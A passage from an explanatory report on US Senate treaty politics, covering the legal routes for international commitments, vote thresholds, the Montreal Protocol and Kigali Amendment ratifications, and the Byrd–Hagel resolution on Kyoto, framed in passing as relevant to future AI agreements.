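# US Senate Ratification Politics from the Montreal Protocol to Kyoto and Paris, and the Durability of AI Commitments

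## How the United States joins and leaves international agreements

Under the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. In March 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, a non-binding statement of the conditions on which the United States should sign a climate agreement. The Kyoto Protocol, completed that December, did not meet those conditions, and no president sent it to the Senate. The Senate has also never voted on the 2015 Paris Agreement, which the United States has joined twice and left twice.

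Legal rules partly explain why these agreements fared so differently and what another government can expect when an American president signs one. The same rules would apply to any agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). A president can commit the country by four legal routes, which differ greatly in what it takes to join an agreement and much less in what it takes to leave.

### From signature to deposit

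An Article II treaty is named after the article of the Constitution that requires the two-thirds Senate vote. Executive branch diplomats negotiate and sign the text, but their signature does not make the United States a party. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. In a memorandum now in the National Security Archive's collection, officials preparing to send the protocol to the Senate noted that the country still had to deposit an instrument of ratification with the UN Secretary-General.

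Next, the president decides whether to send the treaty to the Senate. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting treaty conditions for senators, Rynearson explains that presidents have to submit only the agreements they designate as treaties. Senators have some leverage over that choice. Rynearson recalls a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president sent over a particular agreement. The wait varies. George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris, in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate in September. For the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which covers climate-warming refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the wait lasted from October 2016 to November 2021.

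The treaty then goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report it favourably, unfavourably or without recommendation, or decline to act. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and it can remain before the Senate for decades. However, if the full Senate has not finished with a reported treaty when the Congress ends, the committee must report it again.

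After the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader can move to take it up. Senators may amend the text, but they often go straight to the resolution of advice and consent, the document by which the Senate approves the treaty. Debate can continue indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. The Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote* (2022) records a 64–30 vote to end debate on the Kigali Amendment, a day before the final vote.

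Senators can also attach conditions to the resolution by a simple majority. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's draft resolution, *Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*, had a single declaration, on the amendment's effect in domestic law. On the floor, senators voted 96–0 to add two provisions about China. The first declared that China is not a developing country. The second, a condition, required the secretary of state to propose, before a set meeting of the protocol's members, that they remove China from their list of developing countries. The resolution then passed 69–27, and all 27 senators who opposed it had voted for the China provisions. In *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, Senator Shelley Moore Capito (2022) gave as a reason for voting yes that Congress had already passed the law needed to carry out the amendment.

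After the Senate approves a treaty, the president must still ratify it before the United States joins, and may decline to do so. Ratification is the president's act, although people often speak of the Senate ratifying treaties and the Senate calls its own document a "resolution of ratification". To ratify a treaty, the president has the secretary of state prepare an instrument of ratification, which carries the Senate's conditions, and deposit it with the body that keeps the treaty's records, often the United Nations. With the Montreal Protocol, this went quickly. The Senate voted on 14 March 1988, Melvyn Levitsky of the State Department forwarded the instrument to the White House, and Ronald Reagan signed it on 5 April (Levitsky 1988, *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*).

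### Counting to two-thirds

The threshold moves with attendance, because the Constitution counts the senators present and not all 100 seats. Approval takes the smallest whole number that is at least two-thirds of those voting:

- With 83 voting, as on the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds is 55.3, so approval takes 56 votes and 28 opponents can block it.
- With 96 voting, as on Kigali, approval takes exactly 64 and 33 can block.
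- With all 100 voting, approval takes 67 and 34 can block.

Montreal therefore passed with 27 votes to spare and Kigali with five. Absences matter when the margin is as small as Kigali's. Three absent opponents lower the requirement by two votes, whereas an absent supporter takes away one vote and lowers the requirement by only two-thirds of a vote on average.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists a simple majority as the requirement for Byrd–Hagel. The two-thirds requirement for treaties did not apply because the senators were expressing an opinion, not voting on a treaty. The 95 votes were a warning to negotiators but had no legal effect on what a president could sign.

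The two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block a treaty. In March 1983, two protocols on international aviation failed even though senators voted 50–42 in favor, according to *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 9* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. With 92 senators voting, approval required 62 votes. In a full chamber, a president whose party holds 53 seats needs 14 votes from outside the party, even if no one in the party defects.

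Opponents rarely have to defeat a treaty in a floor vote, because most treaties in trouble never get one. The Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, and a majority leader who sees fewer than 67 votes for it, or who dislikes it, can leave it off the schedule. Neither has to give a reason, so it is hard to tell from the lack of a vote whether a treaty had 60 supporters or 20. The Senate could not vote on Kyoto or Paris because no president submitted them.

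### Three other ways to make a commitment

A president who doubts that a treaty would get enough votes in the Senate can use a congressional-executive agreement, a binding international agreement based on an ordinary law. The law needs a majority in each house, usually with 60 senators willing to end debate, and the president's signature. Congress can pass it after reading the finished agreement, as it has done for large trade deals, but more often it authorizes agreements in advance. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) explains that a statute empowers the president to make agreements of some kind, usually with little concrete guidance, and counts as full consent to whatever the president later negotiates. Congress may learn of the resulting agreement only once it is binding.

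An executive agreement, in the narrower sense, is a binding agreement that the president makes without a new vote in Congress. The authority can come from the president's own constitutional powers, existing laws or an earlier treaty. On most accounts, the president's own powers cover only a few matters, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims. This category is hard to separate from the previous one because it can be unclear whether an old statute authorises a new agreement. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, class Paris as an executive agreement resting on presidential power alone, though other lawyers also trace its authority to the UNFCCC and existing statutes.

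The loosest option is a non-binding commitment, a political statement or pledge that creates no duty under international law. It needs no approval from Congress, and the executive branch maintains that it can make one on practically any subject. Breaking it has no legal consequences, though a government may still keep its word to protect its reputation or because it wants the other side to do the same. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a commitment is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted it was binding.

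Presidents since Bill Clinton have submitted far fewer treaties to the Senate than he did. Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump submitted five in his first three and a half years in office, and Joe Biden three by the end of 2022. Well over 90% of the binding agreements the United States has made since the late 1930s have been executive agreements, a term Hathaway and colleagues use broadly to include congressional-executive agreements. These have also declined, though much less steeply, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

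Many of the international agreements the United States makes are non-binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) collected more than 3,000 of them, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over 20 agencies. By 2016, the last year compared, the non-binding agreements in the collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones reported to Congress. The true number is higher, because agencies had no duty to report non-binding agreements until 2023. Many of them look like treaties. Of the formal ones, 45% contain the word "shall" and 65% have a clause on termination or withdrawal.

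These figures reveal only so much about the Senate, because they count what presidents chose to submit and give a routine arrangement the same weight as a military alliance. But presidents do consider the Senate when deciding what to submit. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

### Getting out

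Leaving an agreement is easier than joining one. Most modern treaties have a withdrawal clause that sets when a party may give notice and when its withdrawal takes effect. Under the Paris Agreement, a country may give notice once it has been a party for three years, and it leaves one year after giving notice. The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the clause allowed, and left on 4 November 2020. Biden accepted the agreement again on taking office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Trump gave notice a second time on 27 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notification, and US membership ended a year later.

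The Constitution sets a rule for entering treaties but not for leaving them. Presidents have ended Article II treaties on their own authority, and courts have declined to rule on whether they may, although some scholars argue that Congress or the Senate must agree. Few dispute that a president can end an executive agreement that rests on presidential power alone. Justice Department lawyers claimed the same freedom over the North American Free Trade Agreement, a congressional-executive agreement. Leaving a non-binding commitment requires no notice. In practice, a president can begin withdrawing from any of these four kinds of commitment alone, even a treaty that needed the votes of 67 senators.

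### Treaties that need a law

Carrying out an international commitment requires someone at home with the power and the duty to do so. A self-executing treaty works as domestic law without further legislation, so courts can apply it directly. A treaty that is not self-executing still binds the United States internationally, but officials need implementing legislation, or powers they already hold under an earlier law, to make companies comply with it.

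The Kigali resolution included a declaration that the amendment is not self-executing, and Capito stressed that approval gave the Environmental Protection Agency no new authority. The agency did not need any because Congress had passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, twenty-one months before the Senate vote. The act requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036 on nearly the same schedule as the amendment. Some opponents of the act complained that it bypassed the Senate's role in treaties. With the Montreal Protocol, the treaty came before the legislation. Regulators first relied on existing powers under the Clean Air Act, and in 1990 Congress added a section to implement the protocol.

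A law of this kind can remain in force after the United States leaves a treaty, or take effect without ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022) noted before the Senate voted that the United States would phase down HFCs under the 2020 act whether or not it ratified the amendment. Staying outside would still have restricted US trade in HFCs, since members must stop trading them with non-members from 2033. The act would also remain in force if a president withdrew from Kigali, because only Congress can repeal it. Other governments may therefore find the statute a better guide than treaty membership to what the United States will do.

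### The record

The ozone and climate agreements have fared very differently in the United States. The UNFCCC is the exception among them because the Senate approved it without a dissenting vote, yet the United States is leaving it. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

| Agreement | US signature, or adoption | Senate action | US status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
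| Vienna Convention (ozone) | Signature, March 1985 | Approval, 1986 | Party |
| Montreal Protocol | Signature, 16 September 1987 | Approval 83–0, 14 March 1988 | Party |
| Four amendments to the Montreal Protocol | Adoption, 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 | Approval of all four | Party to all four |
| UNFCCC | Signature, 12 June 1992 | Unanimous approval, October 1992 | Party until 27 February 2027; notice of withdrawal 27 February 2026 |
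| Kyoto Protocol | Signature, November 1998 | No vote on the treaty; Byrd–Hagel resolution 95–0, 25 July 1997 | Never a party |
| Paris Agreement | Signature, 22 April 2016 | No vote | Not a party; exits 4 November 2020 and 27 January 2026, return 19 February 2021 |
| Kigali Amendment | Adoption, 15 October 2016 | Approval 69–27, 21 September 2022 | Party |

There are four competing explanations for this pattern. The first is that the Senate approves what industry, regulators and Congress have already settled at home, as they had on ozone but never did on carbon dioxide. The second is that senators in 1997 were rejecting specific terms, which bound rich countries but not China or India. The third, more pessimistic, is that the two parties have since moved so far apart on climate that no agreement, however favourable, could get 67 votes. The fourth, held by some lawyers, is that the lack of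 a Senate vote on Paris matters less than it seems, because a president can lawfully join an agreement like that without the Senate.

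## Ozone treaties and the view that domestic agreement comes first

One explanation for the Senate's ozone votes is that senators were approving a policy the country had already largely settled. By the time each treaty reached them, American regulators had the legal power to carry it out, and the companies concerned either wanted the treaty or preferred it to the alternative. Such a treaty is easy for a senator to support because it gives no agency new authority and puts foreign competitors under limits that American firms already face or soon will. Without a domestic law, a vote for the treaty is also a vote to start regulating, and every firm that expects to lose has a reason to seek the 34 opponents needed to block it.

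The view that domestic agreement comes first fits the ozone record well, though not perfectly. The largest American producer was still resisting the Montreal Protocol's cuts when the Senate approved the treaty. Congress and industry had settled almost everything by the time of the Kigali vote, yet most Republicans who voted opposed the amendment.

### The threat of acting alone

In 1977, a decade before the Montreal Protocol, Congress added an ozone section to the Clean Air Act that gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over ozone-depleting chemicals. The next year the agency banned non-essential aerosol uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers also used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents. Section 157 of the act required the EPA to propose controls on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that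 endangers health or welfare, even if the agency could not prove that harm had occurred.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, and under the settlement a court set deadlines for deciding whether CFCs needed more regulation. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (1987), reminded the deputy secretary of state that the case could force the EPA to regulate alone if the talks failed. Bills in both houses of Congress would have cut American production or use by as much as 95%, whatever other countries did.

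American companies preferred a treaty to regulation by the United States alone, which would impose costs on them while European and Japanese rivals went on selling CFCs. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented producers and users, had opposed all controls, but in September 1986 it accepted a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of production capacity. By June 1987, according to Secretary of State George Shultz, American industry officially supported at least a worldwide freeze.

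The Senate wanted more than a freeze, and on 5 June 1987 it voted 80–2 for Senate Resolution 226, which urged negotiators to seek a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50% and then the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Senators worried that the administration was backing away from its own proposal. The Congressional Record index *Ozone* lists articles that senators placed in the record that May, including one on pressure from CFC users and one headed "Regrettable Retreat on Ozone Front". The material for the June debate included a letter from Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, who led the opposition inside the administration, and a letter on skin cancer from the scientist Margaret Kripke.

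### Reagan overrules his cabinet

The senators had reason to worry, because several departments were trying to weaken the American position through the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes a coalition of Interior, Commerce, the White House budget office and others that reopened basic questions about the science early in 1987. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, objected when the State Department and the EPA called for a 95% phase-down of CFCs. He warned that the administration would end up either penalising its own industry or allying itself with Germany's Green Party.

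Shultz argued in a letter to Meese on 1 June that American industry could absorb a 20% cut with existing products and processes. A further 30% would require new substitutes, but companies would have 8 to 12 years to develop them. He thought the worst outcome for industry and consumers would be unilateral American controls, which a court, the Clean Air Act or a new law might force if the talks failed.

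The options paper that the Domestic Policy Council gave Reagan shows that every agency already accepted a freeze at 1986 levels, a grace period for developing countries and the long-term aim of removing the threat to the ozone layer. The agencies disagreed over whether the later cuts should be automatic, meaning that the cuts would happen unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop them. Most agencies would accept an automatic 20% cut, although Commerce and Defense wanted an exemption for CFC-113, which had military uses and no available substitute. Only the State Department and the EPA also wanted the next 30% to be automatic. Six agencies wanted the members to vote again first, and three opposed scheduling the cut at all.

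On 24 June Reagan settled every disputed point by initialling the option that State and the EPA supported. His instructions to the negotiators, which the National Security Archive has published, also called for trade restrictions on countries that did not join the treaty, so that they could not profit from staying out. The White House chose not to publicise the decision.

Benedick later credited Shultz with preventing a reversal. The Archive's account also gives weight to a cost-benefit analysis by the president's economic advisers, who were sceptical at first. Either way, the argument about the treaty's content took place before the treaty was concluded. By the time senators received it, the departments that had fought it had approved the American signature.

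### Twelve weeks in the Senate

The protocol that negotiators signed in September 1987 required countries to freeze CFC consumption, then cut it by 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999. It therefore met the minimum the Senate had asked for in June, though over a long period. On 3 November senators took up another resolution, number 312, on ratifying the protocol.

Later that month Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, summed up the politics for Shultz. Some industries that used CFCs wanted a weaker protocol and some environmental groups and senators wanted a stronger one, but all of them preferred international controls to American controls alone. According to the State Department's report to the president, section 157 gave enough authority to carry out the whole protocol, including its trade restrictions. The protocol imposed no mandatory payments,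 and existing budgets could cover the small American share of its running costs.

The domestic rule and the treaty then moved forward almost together. In December the EPA proposed regulations to phase in the same 50% cut, and on 21 December Reagan sent the protocol to the Senate (Reagan, 1987). Public comment on the EPA's proposal closed on 8 February 1988. Eleven days later the Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty favourably, without reservations (Hackett, 1988, *Executive Calendar*). Senators could see from the proposed rule what the treaty would mean for companies at home.

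The vote came on 14 March, twelve weeks after Reagan's message. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988) gives the result as 83–0, so 17 senators did not vote. Even if all 17 had voted no, the 83 votes in favor would have been 16 more than the 67 required.

The senators who had criticised the protocol had no reason to oppose it, since most of them complained that it did too little. Rejecting it would have delayed the first international cuts, because the protocol could take effect only after eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about 30% of consumption, so either could block the protocol by staying out. Only Mexico had acted sooner than the United States, according to the Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988). When Reagan ratified the protocol on 5 April,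 he called the unanimous vote proof of American willingness to act and urged every other signatory to follow (Reagan Library, 1988).

The producers' position is harder to reconcile with the view that domestic agreement came first. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, saw no need for the treaty's cuts when governments adopted them. A spokeswoman said there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In February 1988 three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in March, the month of the Senate vote, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

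On 15 March, one day too late to affect the Senate, a panel of more than 100 scientists announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by between 1.7% and 3% since 1969. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* reported that by December several major manufacturers had promised to end production altogether.

Before the Senate voted, industry had accepted that regulation was coming and that a worldwide limit was better than an American one, but not necessarily the protocol's content. That was enough to prevent a serious campaign against the treaty. Domestic law therefore mattered partly as a threat. The EPA had not finished its CFC rule by March 1988, but companies knew it had the power, and a court deadline, to issue one.

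### The amendments of the 1990s

Members of the protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment", which needs no further ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each country must ratify separately. The treaty that the Senate approved in 1988 therefore allowed deeper cuts in the original chemicals without another Senate vote.

In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members replaced the 50% reduction with a complete phase-out by 2000 of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. In *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Bush (1991) enclosed the phase-out adjustment only for senators' information. He asked them to approve the London Amendment, which added other chemicals and set up financial help for developing countries.

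| Amendment | Adoption | Main additions | Submission | Senate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | More CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; aid to developing countries | To the Senate, 14 May 1991 | Approval, November 1991 |
| Copenhagen | 23–25 November 1992 | HCFCs (the first substitutes for CFCs), methyl bromide | To the Senate, 20 July 1993 | Committee report 19 November 1993; approval the same month |
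| Montreal | 15–17 September 1997 | Licences for trade; ban on methyl bromide trade with non-members | To the president, 10 September 1999 | Committee voice vote 1 August 2002; later approval |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | Bromochloromethane; limits on HCFC production | To the president, 24 March 2000 | Committee voice vote 1 August 2002; later approval |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | HFCs | To the Senate, November 2021 | Committee voice vote; approval 69–27, 21 September 2022 |

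The Copenhagen Amendment is the clearest case of domestic policy coming first. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2002), the United States and several other countries had already decided to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals faster than the London agreement required. The amendment wrote that faster pace into international law. Clinton sent the amendment to the Senate in July 1993 with his *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, and the Senate approved it within days of the committee's report in November.

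The next two amendments, Montreal and Beijing, moved slowly. Nearly three years passed between the State Department's submission of the Montreal Amendment and the committee's vote. The committee approved both amendments by unanimous voice vote after a single hearing, so the delay did not reflect much opposition.

Senators objected to one feature of the Beijing Amendment. It allowed developing countries to wait until 2016 before limiting HCFC production, and based their limits on their 2015 production. The committee warned that this gave them a reason to expand production in the meantime and urged negotiators not to repeat the arrangement, but it still recommended approval. The Senate had also accepted a ten-year grace period for developing countries in the original protocol, and an aid fund for them in 1991. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997, by contrast, the Senate demanded that developing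 countries take on commitments of their own in any climate agreement.

The Senate did not always vote unanimously on ozone policy. In 1990 it passed Senator Al Gore's amendment on reducing ozone-depleting chemicals 80–16, with 12 Republicans and four Democrats opposed, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 33*. The opponents were well short of the third of the chamber that could have stopped a treaty.

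### Kigali in a divided Senate

The Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, which companies adopted to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage it, but they warm the climate, so the amendment was a climate measure. By 2022 Republicans and Democrats had grown far apart on climate. If prior domestic agreement had secured ratification of the earlier ozone treaties, Kigali tested whether it still could.

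Domestic preparation for Kigali was unusually complete. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, already required the United States to cut HFCs on nearly the same schedule as the amendment. In October 2021, the EPA issued its first rule under the act, which distributed tradable production and import allowances to companies. In *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (National Law Review, 2022), lawyers expected approval to have little direct legal effect at home.

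This time, American manufacturers hoped to gain from the treaty, because they had developed replacements for HFCs that they wanted to export. A 2018 industry report forecast that by 2027 Kigali would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs and raise exports by $5 billion. The US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. The Foreign Relations Committee cleared the amendment by voice vote without Republican opposition, according to a news report carried in Society of Environmental Journalists' *Senate Panel Approves Kigali Amendment Bipartisan Vote*.

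On the floor, supporters gave different reasons for the same vote. Bob Menendez, who chaired the committee, argued in the Congressional Record (2022) that China had invested in older chemicals while American firms led on the alternatives, so joining would move the world market towards American products. Shelley Moore Capito pointed to the existing law. After the vote, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, called Kigali half of the strongest action against climate change that any Congress had taken. A Republican could support the treaty as trade policy without accepting Schumer's description of it.

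The main controversy was over China, which the Montreal Protocol treats as a developing country. Members cannot attach reservations to the protocol, so the Senate could not exempt the United States from any part of it. AHRI, a trade association for equipment makers, expected that ban to keep senators from considering any amendments (*Ratification of the Kigali Amendment*, 2023). Senators Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan got around it with floor amendment 5518, which consisted of two provisions on China's status and did not make American membership depend on whether other governments agreed.

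Menendez accepted the amendment while noting that China's status would be the same whether or not the United States joined. The amendment passed 96–0, but Lee and Sullivan then voted against the treaty.

| Kigali vote, September 2022 | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end debate: yes | 17 | 45 | 2 | 64 |
| To end debate: no | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Final approval: yes | 21 | 46 | 2 | 69 |
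| Final approval: no | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Republican support grew by four votes between the vote to end debate (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 341*) and the final vote (*Senate Vote 343*). The China amendment may have helped by giving Republicans something to cite to their voters. The vote counts don't show whether it did, because a senator could favour the treaty and still want a longer debate.

Democrats and independents supplied 48 of the 64 votes required, so the treaty needed 16 Republicans and got 21. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader and a longtime critic of Democratic climate policy, was among them. But 27 of the 48 Republicans who voted, or 56%, voted against it, including John Barrasso, who had chaired the committee that developed the AIM Act. A domestic law and strong business support were enough to win the necessary Republicans but not most of the party.

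### Was ozone simply cheap and easy?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that domestic agreement explains much. Perhaps the Senate approved the ozone treaties because they cost little and saved many lives. If so, the laws and industry endorsements came about because the problem was easy, and they would not appear for a harder one.

The economics give this objection considerable support. Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the cost. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. These figures came from projections of skin cancer as far ahead as 2165, so their precision is misleading. But even if the costs had been ten times the estimate, the benefits would still have been about ten times the costs.

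The companies that had to comply with the treaty expected it to be difficult. In September 1987 DuPont expected to need five to seven years before it could produce alternatives, which it thought would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. It had already spent $15 million looking for them. The industry alliance estimated that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000. Companies seeking to avoid regulation had reason to give high figures, but the Pentagon was also uncertain enough to ask for an exemption.

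A good ratio of benefits to costs does not produce votes by itself. Many of the people whom the Montreal Protocol would save from cancer had not been born, while the costs fell immediately on firms that could hire lobbyists. In 1987 it took a lawsuit, a broad statute and the prospect of harsher American rules to move those firms from opposing controls to preferring a treaty. Low costs made that change possible, and the legal pressure made it happen sooner.

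The Kigali Amendment also poses a problem for the sceptic. It promised exports and jobs, and domestic law had already imposed most of its costs. If low cost were enough to secure ratification, the vote should have been closer to the 1988 vote on the Montreal Protocol, so something else had come to matter to Republican senators.

However, the ozone votes cannot fully separate the two explanations, because all six treaties came with both existing regulatory powers and manageable costs, and the Senate approved all six. Separating the explanations would require an expensive treaty whose costs Congress had already accepted in domestic law, and none of the ozone treaties fits that description. The safest inference is that domestic agreement can secure Senate approval when a treaty's costs are moderate. The ozone votes do not show that it would also work for an expensive treaty.

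### The ozone commitments in December 2026

The United States is still a party to the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol and all five of its amendments. The Trump administration's withdrawals of January 2026 included the UNFCCC but not the ozone treaties.

The domestic rules have been less stable than the treaty membership. In autumn 2025 the EPA proposed to relax or delay some restrictions on which HFCs manufacturers and installers may use in new refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. Those restrictions are separate from the national phase-down schedule, which is in the act itself. The schedule limits American production and consumption of HFCs to 60% of the baseline through 2028 and lowers the limit to 30% in 2029.

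## Kyoto and the view that the Senate objected to the terms

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years but eventually limited their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas the Kyoto Protocol put no limit on their greenhouse gases. One explanation of the Senate's record is that it opposed Kyoto because of this omission. On this view, senators of both parties objected to a deal in which the United States would cut emissions while China and India did not, and many of them would have considered a fairer one.

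The Senate's debates are solid evidence that Kyoto failed because senators objected to its terms, but much weaker evidence that a treaty on better terms would have won 67 votes.

### An aim without an obligation

When talks on a climate convention began in 1991, the United States wanted a general framework like the Vienna Convention on ozone. European governments wanted targets and timetables like those of the Montreal Protocol, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history of the negotiations. The Americans largely got their way. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* explains that industrialised countries would aim to hold emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, but the UNFCCC contained no legally binding targets. Clayton Yeutter, who coordinated the White House's negotiating policy, wrote to a House committee chairman that the word "aim" did not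 amount to a commitment of any kind.

That made the convention acceptable to companies that opposed regulation. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group funded by energy companies and manufacturers, endorsed ratification in September 1992 but said it was "deeply concerned" about how governments would later interpret the text, according to Climate Files' *1992 GCC UN Framework Convention on Climate Change Statement*.

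The Senate approved the Framework Convention on Climate Change on 7 October 1992 by division, a vote in which senators stand to be counted. According to the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Wendell Ford of Kentucky requested the division, and the presiding officer announced that two-thirds of those present had voted in favour. The Record gives no totals and names no opponents. Some accounts wrongly report a voice vote, and others a count of 92–0. George H. W. Bush signed the instrument of ratification six days after the vote, making the United States the first industrialised country to ratify (Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*).

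All nine senators whose statements appear in the Record supported the convention, but for opposite reasons. Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called it a first step and wanted negotiators to start work on binding targets. Al Gore and the majority leader, George Mitchell, also wanted a stronger protocol, and Joe Biden complained that the convention required only good intentions. Trent Lott, Alan Simpson and Larry Craig praised it because it contained no targets.

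Mitch McConnell worried that a future president might reinterpret the aim as an obligation. Pell publicly assured him that any such change would have to come back to the Senate, and the committee put this in its report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010), administration officials also told senators at the hearings that they would submit any protocol or amendment with binding emissions targets for advice and consent. Presidents could still negotiate targets, but the committee expected a say before the United States accepted them.

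Senators had also put the argument about developing countries in the Record by then. McConnell called a one-sided commitment to targets a "tragic mistake" and doubted that poorer countries would follow the American lead on carbon dioxide as they had on ozone. Craig quoted a calculation Gore had given the Senate that April, which showed that even if every industrial country halved its emissions, growth in the developing world would raise the global total by 250% by 2030.

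### The Berlin Mandate

In April 1993 Clinton adopted the goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which his predecessor had resisted (Justus and Morrissey (1993), in *Global Climate Change*). The voluntary approach to meeting it did not work. By 1997 senators were citing forecasts that the United States would miss the goal by 10% to 13%, and most other industrialised countries were also going to miss it.

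The UNFCCC's members held their first conference in Berlin in the spring of 1995 and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the years after 2000. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, applied only to the countries in Annex I of the convention (the Western industrialised countries, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe). It ruled out new commitments for the other 129 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Those countries kept their existing duties, such as reporting on emissions.

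The exemption followed from the principle that developed countries should take the lead, which the Senate had accepted when it approved the convention in 1992. Those countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases that people had added to the atmosphere, and they could better afford to cut emissions. In 1997, the average American was responsible for about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. But the list of developed countries was already becoming outdated. Mexico and South Korea had joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, since the convention was adopted, and neither had to accept a limit.

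In July 1996, Timothy Wirth, an under secretary of state in the Clinton administration, called for the new targets to be legally binding. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' report on Byrd–Hagel, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), lists the other American proposals. Countries would have an emissions budget and could trade allowances, save them for later years or borrow from future years at a penalty. Developing countries would take part without binding cuts at first and "graduate" to them later. The State Department planned to negotiate their limits after Kyoto.

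### What the resolution required

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced Senate Resolution 98 on 12 June 1997 with Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican who chaired the subcommittee holding hearings on the talks. Byrd told senators that what was good for the "developed goose" should be good for the "developing gander" (Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997)). By the vote on 25 July, Byrd had 64 cosponsors. Including him, the sponsors were 20 Democrats and 45 Republicans (ProPublica's *S.RES.98*), in a Senate of 45 Democrats and 55 Republicans.

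The operative text, in the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), begins with two conditions. Under paragraph 1(A), the United States should not sign any agreement, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that placed new limits on the Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on new "specific scheduled commitments". These had to "limit or reduce" their own emissions and fall within the "same compliance period". Each part of that sentence matters:

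- "Specific scheduled" ruled out a promise to negotiate later, which was the State Department's plan.
- "Limit or reduce" allowed a developing country's emissions to go on rising, provided that it accepted a ceiling or a slower rate of growth.
- "Same compliance period" required the commitments to fall in the same span of years, but did not settle whether they had to start together or be equally strict.

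Paragraph 1(B) added that the United States should not sign an agreement that "would result in serious harm" to its economy. The resolution did not define serious harm or name anyone to judge it. An agreement had to meet both conditions, so a treaty that seriously harmed the economy would have been unacceptable under the resolution even with full participation by China.

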